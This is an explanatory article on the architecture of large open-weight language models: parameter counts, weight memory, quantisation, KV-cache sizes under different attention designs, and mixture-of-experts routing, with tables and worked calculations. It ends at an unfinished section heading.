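| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | V4.1 Flash, by October 2026 | 284B / 13B | 1.6T / 49B | 1 million |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 1T / 32B | 2.8T / 104B | 1 million |
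| MiniMax (MiniMax) | Successor to M3, October 2026 | 230B / 10B | 428B / 23B | 1 million |
| Mistral (Mistral) | Large 4, October 2026 | 119B / 6.6B | 1T / 52B | 1 million |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 4 12B, June 2026 | 5.1B | 30.7B | 262,144 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss, August 2025 | 21B / 3.6B | 117B / 5.1B | 131,072 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 120B vision-language model, October 2026 | 4B | 550B / 55B | 1 million |
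| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Inkling 2 Mini, November 2026 | 26.4B / 3.4B | 975B / 41B | 1 million |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Ergo, December 2026 | one size | 1.1T / 55B | 1 million |

Totals like these are accurate to within a few per cent. The Hugging Face study gives 561 billion parameters for the largest Nemotron and 952 billion for Inkling, while Raschka gives 550 billion and 975 billion. Counts differ partly because it is not always clear which parameters belong to the model. Alibaba's experimental Qwen has a core of 125 billion parameters, another 51 billion in lookup tables for short runs of tokens, and 4 billion in a module that predicts several tokens ahead, so the full download contains 180 billion.

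### A ladder of sizes or one big model

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 in a full range of sizes, with six dense models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models of 30 and 235 billion. Such a range lets a company try out an idea on a small model and then move to a larger one that takes prompts in the same format. It also lets the developer train the small models partly on the outputs of the large ones, as Alibaba did.

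Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, the largest with 30.7 billion parameters, less than a third of the number Kimi K3 uses for a single token. The two smallest are for phones and similar devices, and they hold many of their parameters in tables that supply each layer with a small extra vector per token. Looking up a row takes hardly any computation, so the 5.1-billion-parameter version needs about as much computation as a model with 2.3 billion. Nvidia's Nemotron models range from 4 to 550 billion parameters, which comes closer to covering everything from phones to data centres.

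Moonshot instead released three versions of its trillion-parameter model between January and June 2026, which share the same text network and differ only in later training. Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise starts from the weights of K3, with part of its attention converted to a more efficient form. The company thus gets several products from one enormous pretraining run. DeepSeek offers V4 in two sizes, and even the smaller has 284 billion parameters.

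Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu now concentrate on large models. Hugging Face, as reported by 腾讯科技, attributes this to better quantisation tools, which bring large models to local machines sooner, so a laboratory no longer has to start small and work its way up. This can only be part of the explanation, because going from 16 bits per weight to 4 makes a model four times smaller, whereas the largest Qwen3 is almost 400 times the size of the smallest. At 4 bits, a trillion-parameter Kimi still takes up 500 gigabytes, too much for any phone. When DeepSeek released R1, it covered the smaller sizes by using R1's outputs to train six models from other developers' Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

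### How much memory the weights need

The memory needed to store a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter, which is 2 at 16 bits, 1 at 8 bits and 0.5 at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma 4 | 5.1B | 10 GB | 5 GB | 2.6 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.74B | 13.5 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 29.6B | 59 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
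| BLOOM | 176B | 352 GB | 176 GB | 88 GB |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816B | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1T | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for all its parameters, not just the active ones, because the next token may require any of the experts. Running any model also takes memory for the KV cache and intermediate results.

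Readers can use these figures to check developers' claims. Stanciuc reports that Mistral's quantised Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 processors. Together these have about 720 gigabytes of memory, so this version must average fewer than six bits per weight. At 4 bits, Kimi K3 would nearly fill a server with eight B200s (1,440 gigabytes), leaving almost no memory for the KV cache.

Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit weights would not fit in that combined terabyte, but 8-bit weights would, with about 200 gigabytes to spare. To generate a token, the computers have to read every active weight from memory, which is 42 gigabytes at 8 bits. Each Mac's memory delivers 1.2 terabytes per second, so if the two machines work in turn, reading takes 35 milliseconds and the output cannot exceed about 29 tokens per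 second. With a dense model of the same total size, they would have to read all 816 gigabytes, which would take two thirds of a second per token. Mixtures of experts are therefore well suited to desktop computers with a lot of fairly slow memory.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely, using fewer bits. A simple 4-bit method divides the weights into small groups, say of 32, and processes each group separately.

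1. It finds the weight furthest from zero and divides its size by 7. The result is the group's scale.
2. It divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, which lies between −7 and 7 and fits in four bits.
3. It stores the whole numbers together with the scale.

When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. With a scale of 0.1, they are stored as 7, −3, 1 and 0 and restored as 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the last weight is rounded to zero. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the steps are 18 times finer and 0.04 comes back as roughly 0.039.

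A single extreme weight can make the other weights in its group much less accurate. If the largest weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1, and the other three weights would all become zero. Small groups limit how many weights are affected, but every group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which increases Kimi K3 from 1,400 gigabytes to 1,575. Muse Glimmer would take up about 17 gigabytes, consistent with the under 20 gigabytes that 腾讯科技 gives for its quantised version.

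The effect of quantisation on answers varies by model. In the 4-bit tests of 2022, BLOOM lost much more accuracy than GLM-130B. The GLM team attributed this to the spread of the weights. Some of BLOOM's matrices contain values much further from zero, which require a larger scale, so all the other values are rounded more coarsely. Quantisation that is harmless in one family can therefore reduce accuracy in another, so users have to test the quantised model on the intended task.

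Developers can also train a model to tolerate rounding. In quantisation-aware training, the model makes predictions with rounded weights while the training program adjusts the unrounded ones, so the final weights still work when rounded. MiniMax used this method for the October successor to M3. Zhipu's download page labels GLM-5.3 "fp8", an 8-bit number format.

If a developer does not release a small enough version of a model, others usually do. Many of these versions use GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Hugging Face's snapshot for that month already included a GGUF version. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of model repositories on Hugging Face grew by 21.5 per cent, while the number listed as supporting GGUF grew by 464 per cent.

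## Attention and the memory that long texts need

A model's weights take up the same memory however long the text is, but the KV cache grows with every token and can outgrow the weights in a long text. Since 2023, most families have therefore changed their attention mechanisms to shrink the cache or read less of it at each step.

### Why generation stores keys and values

In a decoder-only model a later token cannot affect an earlier one, so the keys and values in the KV cache stay the same for the rest of the text. Without the cache, a program would have to run the entire text through the network again for every new token. Queries need no storage, because each token uses its own query only once.

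For ordinary attention, the number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × KV heads × head width × bytes per number

For each token, a model stores one key and one value per KV head in every layer. A KV head is a head with its own keys and values, and in BLOOM and LLaMA every head is one. BLOOM has 70 layers with 112 heads of width 128, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number a token takes 2 × 70 × 112 × 128 × 2 = 4,014,080 bytes, or 3,920 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), where the first 2 counts the key and the value. LLaMA-65B, with 80 layers and 64 heads of the same width, needs 2,560 KiB.

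BigScience trained BLOOM on texts of only 2,048 tokens. The attention cache for a text of that length takes up 8.2 gigabytes, compared with 352 gigabytes for the model's weights. A cache for a million tokens would take up 4,014 gigabytes, more than eleven times as much as the weights. Each conversation also needs its own cache, so a provider must store one for every active user.

Long texts take more time as well as more memory. With ordinary attention, the processor reads the whole cache for each new token, which slows generation. Processing the prompt also takes more computation, because the model compares every token's query with every earlier key. A text of N tokens takes about N²/2 comparisons per head, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many.

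### Sharing keys and values between heads

Multi-query attention gives each layer a single set of keys and values, which all its heads share. Each head keeps its own queries, so the heads can still attend to different parts of the text. Zhipu adopted the method in ChatGLM2-6B in June 2023, though the model's configuration has two sets of keys and values for its 32 heads rather than one. This cuts the key-value cache from 448 KiB per token in ChatGLM-6B to 28 KiB, and Zeng and colleagues credit the change with making generation 42 per cent faster.

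Grouped-query attention is a compromise that divides the query heads into groups and gives each group its own keys and values. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads in eight groups. It has the same number of layers and head width as LLaMA-65B but needs an eighth of the cache, 320 KiB per token.

The evidence conflicts on whether grouped-query attention performs as well as ordinary attention. The original study of the method and the Llama 2 paper, both cited in Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, found it about as good, but DeepSeek's tests for its V2 model found it worse. Most developers have accepted whatever loss there is, and the Muse, Marin, Inkling and MiniMax models all use grouped queries.

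### Storing a compressed version

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with V2 in 2024 and kept it in V3. Each layer multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a much shorter vector, the latent, and stores that in place of the keys and values. Other learned matrices can expand the latent into a separate key and value for every head.

The program need not carry out that expansion for every stored token. If U is the matrix that turns a latent c into one head's key, the score for a query q is

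q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

so the program can multiply the query by Uᵀ once and compare the result directly with all the stored latents. A similar step handles the values. Rotary position signals would get in the way, because they rotate each key by a different amount, so DeepSeek's version stores a short extra key that carries the position.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one vector of 576 numbers per token in each layer, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). Grouped-query attention with eight KV heads of width 128 stores 2,048 numbers. Kimi K2 has 61 layers with MLA, so at two bytes per number it needs 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or 68.6 KiB, per token. That is less than a quarter of what Llama 2 70B needs, although Kimi K2 has about 14 times as many parameters.

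In DeepSeek's tests, as Raschka reports them, MLA used less memory than ordinary attention and scored slightly higher. However, it requires an extra matrix multiplication and more complicated code. Zhipu switched from grouped-query attention to MLA with GLM-5, and Mistral uses MLA in Large 4.

A server can shrink any of these caches further by quantising the stored numbers. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes a format that uses roughly 4 bits per number and cuts DeepSeek-R1's cache to 21,960 bytes per token, 3.2 times smaller than at 16 bits.

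### Sliding windows

In a layer with a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, so the program can delete older entries from that layer's cache. Developers mix such layers with global ones, which attend to the whole text. Google's Gemma 2 alternates the two kinds, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for every global one and a window of 1,024 tokens.

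The saving depends on the length of the text. At 131,072 tokens, six layers of Gemma 3 store 131,072 + 5 × 1,024 = 136,192 entries, 83 per cent fewer than the 786,432 they would store if all six were global. Gemma 2 saves only a quarter at its full context of 8,192 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss also alternates the two kinds of layer, but its window is 128 tokens.

Published cache sizes can overstate the memory these models need for long texts. Raschka's gallery lists 850 KiB per token for the largest Gemma 4, more than twice the figure for Llama 2 70B. That counts all 60 layers, but the caches of 50 of them stop growing once the text is longer than the attention window.

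Information from outside the window can reach a token only through the global layers, or indirectly by passing from one window to the next. In Google's own tests, this limit had very little effect on how well Gemma 3 predicted text. But predicting text is not a demanding test of the limit, because most words depend mainly on the ones just before them.

### Choosing which tokens to read

A sliding window excludes distant tokens whatever they contain. Sparse attention picks tokens by their content. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small network called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

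I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

Here j runs over the indexer's own heads, w weights those heads, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Comparing the indexer's q and k vectors takes much less computation than comparing those of the main attention. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the highest-scoring tokens, typically 2,048.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model by continued training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it as the only change to the architecture since V3.1-Terminus, which makes the two models unusually easy to compare. The company found no substantial loss of performance on either short or long texts. Zhipu adopted the method in GLM-5.

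Sparse attention reduces the amount of data that the main attention reads and the number of comparisons it makes, but it does not make the cache smaller. Any token may be selected later, so the program has to keep them all, and the indexer needs stored keys of its own. GLM-5's 78 layers of MLA account for 87.75 KiB per token, but Raschka lists 107.25 KiB. The 19.5 KiB difference matches one index key of 128 numbers per layer.

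The indexer itself still compares every pair of tokens. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) points out that its computation therefore grows with the square of the text's length, though from a lower starting point. At a million tokens, GLM-5's design would read about 20 gigabytes of 16-bit index keys for each new token, compared with less than 0.2 gigabytes for the 2,048 selected tokens. That helps to explain why GLM-5.2, the version with the million-token window, runs the indexer in one layer and reuses its selection in the next three. In *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on three sets of long-text tests changed by no more than the margin of error when it did a quarter of the indexing.

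*Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that tokens the indexer misses contribute nothing to the output. This matters most when the answer depends on a little information from each of very many places, because a selection of 2,048 tokens cannot cover them all.

### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention removes the softmax, which changes what the program has to store. Without it, a token's output is the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. The program can add up the products of keys and values first,

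S = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + …

and then compute the output as Sᵀq. S is a matrix that stays the same size however long the text becomes. In Kimi K3, it has 128 × 128 numbers per head. Once the program has added a token's key and value to S, it can discard them.

The drawback of linear attention is that everything it stores shares one matrix. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of the model-serving program SGLang, gives an example. If a text links the same key first to the value 1 and later to 4, plain linear attention returns their sum, 5. A method called DeltaNet first reads the value already stored under the key, then adds a fraction β of the difference between the new value and the stored one. With β = 1 it returns 4, and with β = 0.5 it returns 2.5.

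Different keys interfere as well. If two keys of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, a query for one also picks up half of the other's value. Only perpendicular keys avoid this, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 of them. A long text therefore has to crowd out some of its own contents, and the newer methods try to control which. Gated DeltaNet, used in Qwen3.5, shrinks the whole matrix by a learned factor at each token. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate factor for each row, so it can keep some features for longer than others:

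Sₜ = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) Sₜ₋₁ + β k vᵀ

Diag(α) holds the factors for the rows, and I is the identity matrix. Mamba-2, which Nvidia uses in Nemotron, shrinks the old contents and adds the new ones without DeltaNet's correction.

Because a fixed memory cannot retain every detail, all three families keep some layers of ordinary softmax attention. Qwen3.5 has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 grouped-query attention layers. The largest Nemotron has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. Only the MLA layers have a cache that grows with the text, by 24 × 576 × 2 bytes, or 27 KiB, per token.

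Kimi K3 also needs about 54 megabytes per request on each of eight GPUs to store the fixed matrices. With MLA in every layer, it would need none of these matrices but would store about 78 KiB more per token. The hybrid therefore uses less memory only for texts longer than about 700 tokens, a threshold that hardly matters for a model meant for very long texts.

| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens | Context window (tokens) |
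|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | Ordinary | 3,920 KiB | 4,014 GB | 2,048 |
| LLaMA-65B | Ordinary | 2,560 KiB | 2,621 GB | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 70B | Grouped queries | 320 KiB | 328 GB | 4,096 |
| MiniMax M3 | Grouped queries, sparse | 120 KiB | 123 GB | 1,048,576 |
| GLM-5.2 | MLA, sparse | 93 KiB | 95 GB | 1,048,576 |
| Kimi K2 | MLA | 68.6 KiB | 70 GB | 131,072 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Gated DeltaNet and grouped queries | 30 KiB | 31 GB | 262,144 |
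| Kimi K3 | KDA and MLA | 27 KiB | 28 GB | 1,048,576 |
| Nemotron 550B | Mamba-2 and grouped queries | 12 KiB | 12 GB | 1,000,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 1.6T | Compressed and sparse | 9.6 KiB | 10 GB | 1,048,576 |

The table's figures are calculated at 16 bits per number and exclude memory that does not grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek V4 needs so little memory because it merges the entries of neighbouring tokens before storing them.

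Developers also combine these methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds DeepSeek's indexer to K3's 24 MLA layers, which raises the cache to 33 KiB per token but lets each step read much less of it. Zhipu's smaller GLM from August 2026 has 34 KDA layers and 11 layers with both MLA and sparse selection.

### Tests of hybrids against full attention

Two finished models usually differ in data and size as well as in attention, so their scores are weak evidence of which attention works better. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One model used MLA in every layer. The other two used three linear layers for every MLA layer, with Gated DeltaNet as the linear layer in one and KDA in the other. The long-text tests used contexts of 128,000 tokens.

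| Test | MLA in every layer | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (short questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

In *Kimi Linear*, the KDA hybrid had the best average score while needing up to 75 per cent less cache than full attention, and at a million tokens it generated text up to six times as fast. The abstract says that the hybrid beat full attention on all the tasks evaluated, but the paper's tables show full attention ahead on LongBench v2, Frames and one of the coding tests.

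The Gated DeltaNet hybrid, the closest of the three to Qwen3.5's design, beat full attention on most short tests but fell behind it on long ones. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise describes less precise retrieval as DeltaNet's weakness and the reason for keeping some full attention. KDA's advantage over Gated DeltaNet has some outside support. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters raised MMLU-Pro by 5 points and mathematics scores by about 2 to 6.

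Moonshot also varied the ratio of linear to full attention layers in smaller models and measured perplexity on unseen text, where lower is better. Perplexity was 5.65 with three linear layers per full layer, 5.66 with one, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. With full attention throughout, it was 5.77. The first two ratios are practically tied, so the main argument for three to one is its smaller cache.

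Qwen3.5's full-attention layers also have a gate that can scale down each head's output. Softmax weights always add up to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token of the text. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, which *Gated Sparse Attention* summarises, the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 47 per cent to under 5. It also kept training stable at higher learning rates. The gate does not reduce the size of the cache, but it has spread beyond Qwen to models including Muse, Marin and Kimi K3.

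Hybrids are harder to serve. Many requests to a provider begin with the same instructions, and a server can process these once and share the resulting keys and values among the requests. This works because ordinary attention only adds entries to the cache. A linear layer overwrites its matrix at every token, so one request would overwrite the state that the next one needs. SGLang deals with this by saving read-only copies at certain points in the text and giving each request its own copy to change. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the rival program vLLM, also singles out this problem.

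### MiniMax's changes of course

MiniMax was early to use linear attention at a large scale, in hybrid models released in 2025. That October it returned to full attention in every layer with M2. Its engineers said that hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but larger ones proved weaker at reasoning that links several pieces of information. They also found the software for linear attention immature, particularly for reusing shared prompt openings and storing the memory in low precision. M2.5, released in February 2026, kept full attention in every layer and needs 248 KiB of memory per token, or about 50 gigabytes at its full window of 196,608 tokens.

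M3 followed in June with a window of a million tokens and sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how a layer handles each token:

1. It divides the text so far into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small index network scores every earlier token, and each block takes the score of its best token.
3. Each group of heads selects 16 blocks, always including the current one.
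4. The heads apply ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048.

Each group of heads can choose different blocks, whereas in DeepSeek's method all the heads in a layer share one selection. Reading whole blocks is easier for a GPU than collecting single tokens from all over memory. The usual training signal cannot reach the index network, because a slight change in a score normally leaves the selection unchanged. MiniMax therefore trains this network to reproduce the main heads' attention weights.

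To test the method, the company trained models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. They scored 67.0, 67.2 and 66.8 on MMLU. Their scores differed more on HumanEval, a programming test (61.0, 64.0 and 57.9). After extra training on long texts, the converted model matched full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens (72.1 against 72.0) and came close on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks (45.9 against 46.5). It scored 2.1 points lower than full attention on the HELMET tasks that involve finding and ranking passages, and Lai and colleagues say the remaining gap in retrieval still needs to be fixed.

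At a million tokens, sparse attention needed 28.4 times less computation per token than full attention. Almost nine tenths of the remaining computation is spent scoring earlier tokens, which limits the reduction to a factor of 32 however long the text is. The measured speedups were smaller, at 14.2 times for processing a prompt and 7.6 times for generation, because selecting blocks takes time and memory access is less regular.

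With M3, MiniMax thus gave up attending to every token but did not go back to linear attention. The model still uses softmax and stores every token's keys and values, so it can reuse most existing software. M3's cache is half the size of M2.5's only because each layer stores half as many numbers per token. The October successor uses sparse attention in all 60 layers, which suggests the company was satisfied with the results.

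### Advertised windows and measured performance

A context window is the longest text a model accepts, and developers set its length in different ways. Qwen3.5 handles 262,144 tokens natively and about a million with YaRN, a method that rescales its position signals. Baidu pretrained ERNIE 5.5 Flash on texts of up to 128,000 tokens but supports a million in use. Domyn trained its small Edge model on texts of up to a million tokens but recommends 262,144. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits Upstage's new architecture, a KDA hybrid, with extending the model's usable context from 128,000 tokens to a million.

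None of these numbers indicates how well a model uses the text. MiniMax's full-attention test model averaged 72.0 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, but its scores varied widely by task. It scored 96.6 at finding several facts planted in unrelated text and 97.8 at following a chain of variable assignments, but only 47.8 at answering questions and 46.4 at picking out the most frequent words. In Moonshot's comparison, all the models scored about 80 or more on RULER, yet none scored above 30 on MRCR, which asks for one particular reply from a long conversation full of similar ones.

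These were research models with much less training than the flagships, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to the performance of Kimi K3 or MiniMax M3. The matched comparisons measured speed at a million tokens but quality only at 128,000, so they don't show whether sparse and hybrid attention still match the quality of full attention near the advertised context limit.

How much damage a change appears to do can also depend on the test. *Multi-layer Indexer* cut the indexing in DeepSeek-V3.2 to one thirty-second of the original amount without retraining the model, and the model's score on LongBench fell by only 2.7 points. On LongBench v2, a harder set with longer texts, it fell by 29.8 points.

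## Feed-forward layers: dense networks and mixtures of experts

The feed-forward networks in each layer together hold about two thirds of the parameters in BLOOM, LLaMA and GLM-130B, so they are the obvious place to enlarge a model or save computation. Most of the large recent models do both by replacing the single dense network with a mixture of experts.

### Dense networks and the gate

BLOOM has the older kind of network, without a gate:

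FFN(x) = W₂ GELU(W₁x)

LLaMA and GLM-130B add a third matrix, V:

SwiGLU (LLaMA): FFN(x) = W₂ (Swish(W₁x) ⊗ Vx)

GeGLU (GLM-130B): FFN(x) = W₂ (GELU(W₁x) ⊗ Vx)

The operator ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both are close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.

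If an entry of Vx is 0.5 and the matching entry of W₁x is 2, Swish turns the 2 into 1.76 and the product is 0.88. If the entry of W₁x is −3 instead, Swish gives −0.14 and the product is −0.07. W₁ can therefore reduce a feature computed by V to almost zero.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced both gated versions, along with the narrower inner width that Meta later used in LLaMA.

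| | BLOOM-176B | LLaMA-65B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Inner width | 57,344 | 22,016 | 32,768 |
| Feed-forward parameters per layer | 1.64B | 0.54B | 1.21B |
| Feed-forward parameters in all layers | 115B | 43B | 85B |
| Share of the whole model | 65% | 66% | 65% |

The gate helps at equal size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), models with 223 million parameters reached a final loss of 1.863 with GELU, 1.807 with GeGLU and 1.806 with SwiGLU. Swish without a gate reached 1.865, so the improvement came from the gate and not from the shape of the activation curve. The difference of 0.057 between GELU and SwiGLU means the SwiGLU model gives the correct token about 6 per cent more probability on average. The gate slowed training by less than 2 per cent.

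These results do not favour LLaMA's gate, SwiGLU, over GLM-130B's. SwiGLU still became the usual choice, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that adopted it.

### How a mixture of experts processes a token

In a mixture of experts, each layer has its own experts and its own router, a small matrix with one row per expert.

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by its matrix, which gives one score per expert.
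2. The program selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the vector. Each is an ordinary feed-forward network, usually a gated one.
4. The program rescales the chosen scores so that they add up to one, multiplies each expert's output by its score and adds the results.
5. If the design includes a shared expert, which processes every token, the program adds its output too.

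With the residual addition, the result is

y = x + E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts and gᵢ are their weights. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and selects two. The first two get weights of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and the other two do no work.

Developers train the experts and the router together, without assigning any expert a topic such as law or chemistry. The selection of experts can change from token to token and from layer to layer. In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) lists the right way to analyse expert specialisation among the open questions.

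A shared expert processes every token, so it can learn what is common to all of them and the other experts don't each have to. Developers disagree about whether a shared expert is worth having. Alibaba left it out of Qwen3-235B but included one in Qwen3-Next a few months later, while Meta's Muse Spark Open has none.

### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Without correction, a few experts can end up with most of the tokens. An expert that does well early receives more tokens, improves further and then receives even more. Li points out that an expert learns nothing from tokens that go elsewhere, so one that receives few tokens may stay untrained for a long time. Uneven load also wastes hardware, because large models spread their experts over many GPUs and a layer cannot finish before the busiest GPU does. Some early systems capped the number of tokens per expert and let the surplus skip the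 layer's experts.

The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that the training program adds to the prediction error. A common form is

α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally loaded experts, the part after α is 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1. If one expert gets 70 per cent of the tokens and the others 10 per cent each, with matching probabilities, it rises to 2.08. Choosing α is difficult because a weak penalty leaves the load uneven, while a strong one sends tokens to experts that predict them less well.

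The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative that gives every expert a bias, which affects the expert's selection but not its weight. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. In the example with four experts, suppose the second is overloaded and the third underloaded for 51 steps. Their adjusted scores are then 0.549 and 0.551, so a token with the same original scores now goes to the third expert. That expert's weight still comes from its original score of 0.5.

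DeepSeek also kept a very small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. In its tests on models with about a billion parameters, the bias method and an auxiliary loss that balanced a whole batch of texts both reached a validation loss of 2.253, compared with 2.258 for an auxiliary loss that balanced each text separately. The gain therefore seems to come more from relaxing the penalty than from removing it, so that a text full of program code, for instance, can use some experts more than others.

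Later work mostly changes how the bias is adjusted. According to *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Kimi K3 calculates each adjustment from the distribution of the margins between routing scores, whereas DeepSeek uses a fixed step. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) improves on Kimi K3's method by computing the distribution over the whole batch instead of averaging results from separate processors. The paper tests only one model size with one random seed.

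### DeepSeek-V3 in numbers

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The first three of its 61 layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and each token uses eight of the routed experts. The model's width is 7,168, and each expert's inner width is 2,048.

- One expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million parameters
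- All experts in one layer: 257 × 44.0 million = 11.3 billion
- All experts in 58 layers: 656 billion
- Experts that one token uses: 9 × 58 × 44.0 million = 23 billion

The experts thus account for 98 per cent of the model's parameters but only about 62 per cent of the active ones. The remaining 14 billion or so parameters are in attention, the three dense layers and the vocabulary matrices, and almost all of them are active for every token. This limits how much sparser routing can reduce the active count. Using four routed experts per token instead of eight would lower it only from 37 billion to about 27 billion.

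The total parameter count depends on the size of the experts as well as their number. GLM-5 has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-4.7, and Raschka attributes the growth mainly to the rise from 160 to 256 experts per layer. By the dimensions he gives, the size of each expert grew by the same factor of 1.6, from 23.6 million parameters to 37.7 million, while the number of layers fell from 92 to 78.

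### From 2 of 8 experts to 16 of 896

Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, has eight large experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 46.7 billion parameters in total, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because the experts share a single set of attention weights.

DeepSeek's researchers then divided the large experts into smaller ones and let each token use more of them. This gives the router far more combinations to choose from for the same amount of computation. Mixtral's router has 28 possible pairs, whereas there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256. Most of those combinations are probably useless, but even a small fraction of them gives the router much finer control.

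| Model | Released | Total / active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Shared experts | Active share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7B / 12.9B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671B / 37B | 256 | 8 | 1 | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400B / 17B | 128 | 1 | 1 | 4.3% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T / 32B | 384 | 8 | 1 | 3.2% |
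| gpt-oss (larger) | August 2025 | 117B / 5.1B | 128 | 4 | 0 | 4.4% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744B / 40B | 256 | 8 | 1 | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 (larger) | April 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 384 | 6 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | 896 | 16 | 2 | 3.7% |

Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick have the same number of active parameters because each sends a token to one routed expert and one shared expert, although Scout has 16 routed experts per layer and Maverick has 128.

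The active share fell most sharply between Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3. Since then the large models have mostly stayed between 3 and 6 per cent, and Kimi K3 uses a slightly larger share of its parameters than Kimi K2. The largest Nemotron, at 10 per cent, is well above the rest.

Some models use more computation on some tokens than on others. Meituan's LongCat model of November 2026, included in Raschka's gallery, selects 12 experts for each token from a pool of 768 ordinary experts and 128 that return their input unchanged. A token needs less computation when some of its selected experts are of the second kind.

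### Latent experts

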